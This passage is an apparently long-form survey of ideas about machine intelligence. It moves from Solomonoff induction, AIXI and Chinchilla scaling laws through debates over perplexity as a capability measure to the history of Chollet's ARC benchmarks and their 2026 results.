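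S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × q(x),

where q(x) is the probability that program q gives to x. As data comes in, programs that predicted badly contribute less and less.

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so S(x) ≥ 2^−ℓ(q) × q(x) for every q. Taking −log₂ of both sides shows that the predictor's total log loss is at most that of q plus ℓ(q) bits. If the best program for some data is 1,000 bits long, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more than that program, even though nobody had to know in advance which program was best. Over a million tokens, that is an average of at most a thousandth of a bit per token.

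Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action in 2000 with an agent he called AIXI. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could have produced its history so far, weights each by 2^−length, and calculates how much reward each program would give under every possible plan. It then takes the first action in the plan with the highest weighted total reward.

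In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence. An agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^−K × V. K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, and V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect to earn there. Succeeding in many environments raises the score, and simple environments count for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction.

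If we accept this definition, all of intelligence has a very simple core that fits in one line of mathematics. But AIXI, like Marr's one-line statement of the aim of chess, specifies the best action without giving a usable way to find it.

No computer can run AIXI. To weight the programs, it would need the output of each one, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of these. A computer could run more and more programs side by side and add in their weights as they matched the data. Its estimate would approach the correct value, but there would be no way to calculate the remaining error. Capping the length and running time of the programs makes the problem computable, but there are more than 10³⁰⁰ programs of up to 1,000 bits, an extreme case of Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. An approximation that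 Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011 learned to play noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man with part of the game hidden.

The weights are also a problem because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. For prediction, changing the language increases the total loss by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator. AIXI has no such guarantee. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a perverse choice of language, AIXI can predict with near certainty that any departure from some fixed routine will end all reward forever, so it never tries anything else. They also showed that for any computable agent there is a language in which it scores almost as high on the Legg–Hutter measure as any agent can. Minsky and Papert had argued that fast learning requires prior structure, and even in this very general theory, the choice of language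 supplies that structure.

### The Hutter Prize and the size of the compressor

Since 2006, Hutter has offered prize money for compressing an excerpt of Wikipedia. The excerpt is now the first billion bytes of a snapshot from March 2006. The size of an entry includes the program that unpacks the text, because otherwise a contestant could store the text in the program and submit an almost empty file. The contest therefore tests how short people can make a complete description of the text using modest hardware. Hutter reasons that grammar and facts about the world make text more predictable, so a program that uses them should produce a smaller file.

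Hutter also worked on the 2023 study with Delétang, which drops the condition about size for its main results. The team tested Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters trained on web text and books, on small grey patches of photographs and snippets of audiobooks, both supplied as bytes. In the detailed results, Chinchilla compressed the images to 48.0% of their original size and the sound to 21.0%. (The abstract gives lower figures of 43.4% and 16.4%.) At best, PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, compressed the audio to 30.3%.

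A text predictor that compresses images better than specialised programs has evidently learned something that goes beyond text, but it is harder to tell how much. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a model could save a good deal of space just by learning to expect more of whatever it has just received. Still, not every text predictor can compress images. A small network trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the image data.

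The prize's rules count the size of the network. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and the test files were one gigabyte each, so under those rules its compressed images would be about 140 times as large as the originals.

Delétang and colleagues mention a fairer method for large networks, in which the receiver starts with an untrained network and trains it on the text while decompressing it. The sender then has to supply the training code but not the parameters. This required too much computation to do with their models. Chinchilla's parameters fill 140 gigabytes, whereas the code that trains such a network is tiny by comparison. Critics who cite the parameters as proof that intelligence is complicated are measuring the trained system, while someone who thinks the core is a short learning method would measure the code.

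### What more computation buys

Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as the model grows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more text. They fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

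L is the loss, measured in natural logarithms, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the added loss from using a finite network and finite data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

Most large models of the time had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. The team calculated that Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, should have been about a quarter as large and trained on about four times as much text. They built Chinchilla to test this. The table shows the results of their formula for both models and for two imaginary successors, each with ten times the parameters and ten times the text of the one before.

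| Model | Computation (Chinchilla = 1) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | about 1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 × size and text | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 100 × size and text | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

A hundred times more computation lowers the loss by about 0.12, which reduces the perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1. The next hundredfold increase lowers the loss half as much.

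A small drop in loss can come with a noticeable gain in ability. Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with about the same amount of computation, but on exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%, Chinchilla got 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Lower loss generally helped, but Hoffmann and colleagues could not have used the formula to predict which subjects would improve.

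Later work has revised the details of both the Chinchilla paper and the compression study. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the data and got a significantly different floor, about 1.82. The advice to increase size and text together has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it. The rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers now deliberately go far beyond that because a smaller network with extra training is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Extrapolation remains risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the original runs well but becomes less accurate the more computation a new run uses beyond that of the runs it was fitted to.

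### Sutskever on prediction and its limits

The best-known explanation of why predicting text might produce something like intelligence comes from Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers and a co-founder of OpenAI. In interviews in 2023, he argued that a model can predict the next token well only if it understands the reality that led someone to write it. He gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. To predict that name, he argued, the model has to have followed the clues.

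The detective-novel example is a good one, but by a rough calculation, a model gains very little from solving the case. If there are eight equally likely suspects, knowing the culprit reduces the loss by three bits. At Chinchilla's calculated loss of about 2.8 bits per token, the total loss on a 100,000-token novel is about 280,000 bits, so solving the case reduces it by about a thousandth of one percent. Learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases reduces it much more, so training can lower the loss a long way before it puts much pressure on the model to reason like a detective.

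The argument is therefore strongest for a perfect predictor, which no one has. A real model can have a low loss and still only guess at the murderer, so researchers have to test how far trained predictors learn the laws behind their data. The calculation also helps to explain why scaling has worked despite its diminishing returns. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, the last small reductions in loss may require the most understanding.

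In November 2025 Sutskever, by then running his own company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, now with very large computers. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. These remarks are compatible with what he said in 2023, although some took them as a retreat. Prediction could be the right goal even if scaling up the same method is a poor way to get closer to it.

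### Perplexity as a yardstick

A year later, on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki published figures that bear on both statements. They give the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured after training on prediction alone. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. The figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's because code is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

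Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He therefore proposed that AI companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

His own data make it hard to treat perplexity as a complete measure of intelligence. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nobody who used both would call them equally capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from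 reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward signal strengthens what worked.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after the prediction stage. But one of his main objections to a limit based on loss was that it would leave the reinforcement learning stage unrestricted, because loss does not depend on that stage. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's argument, notes that companies would then have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

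Per-token loss is also hard to compare across companies because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 12 bits to store the same sentence. If one splits it into four tokens, its loss is 3 bits per token and its perplexity is 8. If the other splits it into six, its loss is 2 bits and its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the sentence no better. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) warns that Anthropic's models would look better than OpenAI's for this reason. Dividing the total bits by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the problem, and Hoffmann and colleagues already did so in some of their comparisons. This change does not address Kaplan's worry that the measure misses later training.

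In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress perplexity misses in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast over time as they did among the best open-weight models overall (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, prediction accounts for a large part of recent progress, but well short of all of it.

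A defender of prediction can reply that reinforcement learning works so well only because it starts from a network that has already learned to predict, and that the later training draws out abilities the network gained through compression. This is Pachocki's view. The figures are consistent with it but don't establish it, since they show only that two models can predict equally well and differ greatly in what they can do.

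### Scale or better methods

The loss in OpenAI's data also began to fall faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 published models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as confirmation that pretraining still has room to improve.

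Under Hoffmann's formula, the loss should fall more and more slowly unless computation grows at an increasing rate. A sudden acceleration therefore means that OpenAI used far more computation, found better methods, or both. It could also be partly an artefact, because the set of test code is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might come from the measurement, though Don't Worry About the Vase considers this unlikely.

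gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have applied the accumulated improvements in larger training runs, using computing power that it already had. On this account the acceleration is a one-off release of delayed progress, and both scale and methods contributed. gw does not claim to know that this is right, only that other explanations have to beat it, which seems fair.

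Evidence from Anthropic supports a larger role for methods. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR investigation, in which investigators estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. They were confident that faster growth in computation did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence they found most informative. They measured performance on tasks, so the finding does not explain OpenAI's loss curve, but it makes a purely computational explanation less plausible.

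"Better methods" can also mean better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They could not compare losses fairly across different training texts, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Models trained on the 2025 text reached a given score with about a twelfth of the computation required with the 2019 text. Improvements to the models themselves reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7.

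Patel and Han's largest runs used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's computation, and they caution that careful selection of text may matter less for large networks, which have room to learn more. They also think the newer designs helped mainly by making enormous training runs possible, a benefit that small-scale tests can't measure.

Even so, the result complicates the idea that prediction is the core. The goal has stayed the same since IBM's trigrams, and a good share of the measured progress came from people choosing better text to predict. In 2019 a typical public collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 researchers were filtering scrapes of the whole web with classifiers trained to pick out text that improves a model. Solomonoff's predictor would not need this filtering, because it can extract whatever pattern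 the data contains. Real networks learn much more from some text than from other text, and the theory of ideal prediction does not explain which text they will learn more from.

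## The ARC puzzles and efficient learning of new tasks

Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in 2019 that we should consider this when judging a system's intelligence. If two students pass the same exam, but one needed a week to prepare and the other needed ten years, we don't think they are equally quick. Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test how well a system learns something new from very little experience. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but AI systems did badly on them for about five years. By the end of 2026, AI systems had largely solved all three versions of the test, and there are two different accounts of how they did it.

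### Buying skill

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts its argument with chess. In the 1970s, many researchers assumed that a machine would need planning, learning and general reasoning to play chess well, because people do. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov without most of these abilities, and neither the program nor the knowledge used to build it was much use beyond similar board games.

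Chollet concluded that developers can "buy" skill at a known task by writing in knowledge or adding training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. It would barely generalise, but with unlimited data it could play almost any video game well. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were not very different. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways within days to beat it.

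He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over many tasks, of

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Skill is how well the system does the task after training. Chollet measures the other quantities relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, and anything it fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing if you have only the initial system and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

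With invented numbers, here are three systems that all reach a skill of 0.9 on the same task:

| System | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.45 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 × 0.5 / 3.0 = 0.15 |
| Pre-programmed system | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.05 / 1.0 = 0.045 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank all three equally. On Chollet's measure, the fast learner is three times as intelligent as the slow one, which needed to see the same information several times. The pre-programmed system needed hardly any practice because its developers had already supplied nine tenths of the solution.

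Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. (AIXI has the same problem.) The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests.

Chollet doesn't believe in universal intelligence. He cites a theorem that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a learner that is good at some problems must start with assumptions that suit them. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but worse than a very crude rule at finding the longest one. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which is real and fairly general but would be no help on the surface of Venus. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all agents on one absolute scale, and writes that AI is not "a single one-time riddle to be solved". So he isolates one ability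 to measure, but doesn't claim that a single simple mechanism produces it.

Some readers think even this is an overstatement. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes the definition but doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently.

### One grid puzzle

The original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which Chollet kept secret. Each puzzle has about three examples, each pairing an input grid with an output grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver gets a new input grid and has to construct the matching output, including working out its size. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, although the original rules allowed three attempts. As with Copycat's letter strings, the solver must work out what changed in the examples and make the corresponding change to the new grid.

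In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. The red object might start four cells above the blue one in the first example and two cells to its left in the second.

1. The solver groups neighbouring cells of the same colour into objects and finds one red and one blue object in each grid.
2. It compares inputs with outputs. The blue object stays where it is, while the red one keeps its shape and moves.
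3. "Move red down four cells" fits the first example but fails on the second, where red moves right.
4. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both.
5. In the test grid, blue is above red. The solver moves red upwards, although neither example shows anything moving up.

The puzzles involve no words or cultural symbols. Chollet tried to restrict them to ideas about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and basic geometry, which people are born with according to one theory in developmental psychology. Each puzzle has its own rule, which he hoped would prevent developers from programming in the answers or generating endless practice data.

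Chollet expected a successful solver to use program synthesis, which means searching for a program that turns each example input into its output. Researchers would first write a small programming language with commands for the basic ideas, such as finding objects or moving one until it touches another. The solver would combine these commands into many candidate programs, keep the ones that work on the examples, and submit the answers from the best three. He thought writing this language was critical to progress towards general AI.

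He also listed the test's weaknesses. Nobody had shown that a high ARC score predicts success at anything else, and the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He called his claims highly speculative and said they might prove as wrong as the earlier hopes about chess.

### The record up to 2025

The first public contest, in 2020, attracted 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper Chollet co-wrote, reports that such solvers dominated for the next three years. Scaling did not help much at first. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024.

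Two new methods changed this in 2024. The first was test-time training, in which a neural network is trained further on a puzzle's examples before it answers. Since there are only three examples, developers usually create more by rotating the grids and swapping the colours. Test-time training raised the best contest score on the secret puzzles to 53.5%.

The second was the reasoning model, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to get better at writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers. On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's o3, which solved 75.7% of the test puzzles within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a genuine advance and guessed that o3 was in effect searching through possible solutions written in ordinary language. He did not consider it human-level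 general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. A team from NVIDIA won that year's contest with a score of 24%, using a 4-billion-parameter network, artificially generated puzzles and test-time training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost at $0.20 per puzzle.

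Commercial models made faster progress, but the foundation came to distrust some of it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it supplied the grids as plain numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's working nevertheless matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, the colours ARC uses for them. This is good evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. A company could also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own answers, and train on the reasoning that worked. The model's skill would then come from a large amount of training data, and keeping the real test puzzles secret does not prevent this.

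### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on March 25, 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions. There are no instructions and no stated goal. A person playing the game called ls20 might go through these steps:

1. Pressing keys shows that some of them move a small block through a maze.
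2. A bar gets shorter with every move, and the player loses one of three lives when it runs out. Wandering about is therefore costly.
3. A pattern in the corner of the screen resembles a pattern at what looks like an exit, but it is turned a different way. Moving the block to the exit doesn't work.
4. When the block crosses a certain tile, the pattern in the corner rotates. The player guesses that the pattern is a key.
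5. The player crosses the tile until the two patterns match and then goes to the exit, which ends the level.

Someone pressing keys at random would win the first level once in 355 tries. Later levels are harder and build on what the player has learned.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a fairly typical successful person needs 10 actions for a level and the AI system needs 100, the foundation squares the system's efficiency, 10/100, to get a score of 1% for that level. Later levels count more toward the game's score. In a five-level game, a system that completes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as the person, gets 25% on each of them and 10% for the game.

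The foundation had ten people try each game, and it kept a game if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game without training, but an average person would not finish them all.

At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. Scores had not improved two months later, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

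### Remembering the last move

OpenAI thought Sol's score was too low for a model that had solved an old problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that passes inputs to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. OpenAI wrote a harness that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed it when it grew too long (compaction). With this harness, Sol's score rose to 38.3%.

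The Decoder compared this with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored, but the two figures probably come from different sets of games. The word "tripled" fits Sol's earlier 13.3% on the public games, which are easier, but not its 7.8% on the secret ones.

GPT-6 Astra gave a cleaner comparison in September, because the foundation tested it on the secret games with both the standard harness and a "provider adapter". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and uses compaction. GPT-6.2 Astra and other models have since taken the same test, and Faisal (2026) reported their results in December in *ARC Prize 2026*.

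| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

A model's parameters are the same in both columns, so GPT-6 Astra's lower score does not show that it was unable to work out the games. Astra performed like a person who loses their train of thought after every move and has to start again from a few notes. The effect of extra reasoning supports this. With the standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7%, whereas with the adapter every setting from medium upwards scored at least 98%. The adapter was also cheaper. Under the standard harness, Astra seems to have spent much of its effort working things out again.

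The adapter stores the model's own reasoning and contains no strategy for any game, so the gap also doesn't mean that the adapter supplied the answers. Other harnesses do include human ideas about how to play. The foundation tested one, built at Duke University, with Claude Opus 4.6, and the score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a more general procedure, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests them against what happens, and plans with them. Their results cover only the public games, so they are weaker evidence of generalisation than Astra's.

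The standard score seems unfair, since people can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But the adapter makes companies harder to compare, because each one preserves reasoning in its own way and outsiders can't read what it has stored. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" in July and said he could accept different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

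Neither column measures everything in Chollet's formula. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it learned each game from very little experience. But the scoring doesn't count how much the model reasons between actions or what it learned in training. The best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, and a person usually needs only a few minutes per game. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found efficiency gaps of more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy on the ARC tests. ARC-AGI-3 has therefore shown that a model can learn new games in few moves, but not how much prior knowledge this required, which was half of Chollet's original complaint.

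### Small networks, symbols and agents

The annual ARC contest has tighter limits, requiring entries to run offline on modest hardware, so nobody can enter a large commercial model. According to Faisal, the organisers announced the 2026 results on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the secret puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and that track's grand prize is still unclaimed.

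Contestants and hobbyists have tried very different methods on ARC, which makes it useful for comparing them. Some trained small networks from scratch only on the puzzles. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, trains a new network for each puzzle and looks for the most compact description of its grids. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC solved 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained for an hour and a half on one gaming GPU. It learned from all the puzzles' examples together, including those in the test puzzles, whose answers were hidden. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

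Vakde aims for sample efficiency, which measures how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. He excludes language models from his comparisons, as well as systems trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles. This is close to the spirit of Chollet's formula, because a network trained from scratch can't get its score from earlier training on text. Such networks are also improving. In 2026 one with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

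*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that Case and Danger built to find out how far symbolic methods could go alone. It runs an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most promising programs and keeps the best results. The search favours programs that are short and reproduce the examples accurately. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on the innate ideas Chollet listed, steer it towards likely steps.

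AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, thousands of times less than the 2025 winner. This is impressive because the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Of all these systems, AlexNot is the closest to the solver that Chollet sketched in 2019, although people supplied its building blocks, which count as priors. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. When they combined AlexNot with NVIDIA's winning network from 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which suggests that the two solve partly different puzzles.

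The highest scores came from agents built on language models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the agent write and test programs separately, and another process inspects and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which it can consult after the earlier moves have dropped out of the model's input. On the public leaderboards, the agents scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

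Frieder concludes that no single component was decisive and that the scores came from many complementary choices in design and training. This is evidence against the idea that one clever trick would solve the puzzles, but it only concerns what to add to a language model. Frieder's agent scored more than 50 points higher on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard than the best network trained from scratch that Faisal mentions. The two systems differ in many other ways, but the language model's general training on text and code is probably responsible for much of the gap.

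### Two readings of the result

On one reading, Chollet isolated a problem and scaled systems solved it. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, learned games that were not public in fewer moves than most people who tried them, using a harness that contained no information about the games. Nobody had to give it an explicit list of innate ideas or a special programming language. On this view, machines mastered ARC as they had mastered chess, although this time the system can also do many other things.

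Chollet himself takes the results to show the limits of scaling. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that years of larger models and more training text barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, and that language models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on it in March 2026. Scores rose when developers let systems adapt to each puzzle by training on its examples, reasoning at length, or writing programs and testing them. ARC Prize (2025) uses the term "refinement loops" for methods that repeatedly propose, check and improve an answer. Chollet had called for search and adaptation in 2019, when most of the field was relying on larger networks and more data.

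The order of events supports Chollet, but his advice in 2019 was more specific than adding search. He wanted researchers to hard-code the innate ideas and write the language in which the solver would search. The most successful systems instead learned the equivalent of both in training. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and devised a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. This looks a lot like the special-purpose language that Chollet expected people to write, except that the model produced it during the game.

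Sutton recommended search as well as learning, so the need for search doesn't refute him either. It counts against the narrower claim that training ever larger networks to predict text would be enough by itself.

Both readings assume that a high score reflects a general ability to learn. *PotARCin* (2026) questions this for ARC-AGI-1 by asking whether a system that produces the right grid has learned the rule well enough to reuse it on closely related problems. Some solvers are also highly specialised. In late 2025 the company Poetiq got strong ARC results by having GPT-5.2 write, run and repair a program for each puzzle. According to The Decoder, an observer doubted that this would transfer to practical work, and Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was not. Astra's results are harder to dismiss in this way, although outsiders can't check whether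 its training included similar games.

### Does the target keep moving?

Chollet's position has changed less than the scores. In April 2026, before Astra, he and his colleagues wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models can automate any field in which the underlying model knows enough and a computer can check the answers exactly. They considered these requirements a serious limit, because people can reason well about things they know little about. They also thought that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce major new ideas were "still well outside our reach". By December, according to Faisal, the ARC Prize team was citing AI proofs of famous mathematical problems as products of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. Mathematical proofs can be checked, so these results fit the April account, but they make the limit look much less restrictive.

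Defenders of AI have long complained that whenever a machine does something that seemed to need intelligence, people decide that it didn't need intelligence after all. Chollet replied in 2019 that a chess program displays the intelligence of the people who wrote it, and that only a test of learning new tasks could show intelligence in the machine. He meant ARC to be such a test. When systems began to pass it, he and his colleagues released a harder version, and then another. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target".

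In his comments on o3 in December 2024, Chollet gave a condition for ending the series of ARC tests, that nobody can come up with new tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A series of tests is a sensible way to find out whether such tasks still exist, and the games test exploration and goal-setting, which the earlier grid puzzles could not. Chollet had also suggested in 2019 that an interactive test would measure learning more directly. But under this rule, passing any one version proves little, and each new version may mainly reflect whatever current models happen to be bad at. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that ARC measures aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence.

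The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. That would be a larger change than the previous two. Chollet's case for ARC rested on tasks that ordinary people can do without preparation, and it's unclear whether many people can invent new ideas on demand. If they can't, a low score on ARC-AGI-4 would no longer show that AI lacks something people have.

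## World models and causal structure

GPT-6 Astra beat the ARC games by writing down each game's rules and using them to plan. Many cognitive scientists think intelligence consists largely of doing this. They see the core problem as how to build a world model, an internal representation of how a situation works that can be used to predict the effects of an action.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) contrasted this view with the neural networks of the time. They wrote that in pattern recognition, a learner looks for features that predict a label or a reward across many examples. In model building, the learner works out what causes what, and uses that model to explain what it sees, imagine alternatives and make plans. They listed several core ingredients, including a basic grasp of physics and of other people's goals, both of which infants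 show early. But they called model building the hallmark of human learning, and thought pattern recognition was useful mainly for speeding it up.

### Characters and Frostbite

Lake and colleagues cite Hofstadter and, like him, began with letters. The best networks of the time misread only 0.2% of handwritten digits, but they had trained on 6,000 examples of each digit. A person can learn an unfamiliar character from one example, and can then draw it, divide it into strokes and invent new characters in the same style.

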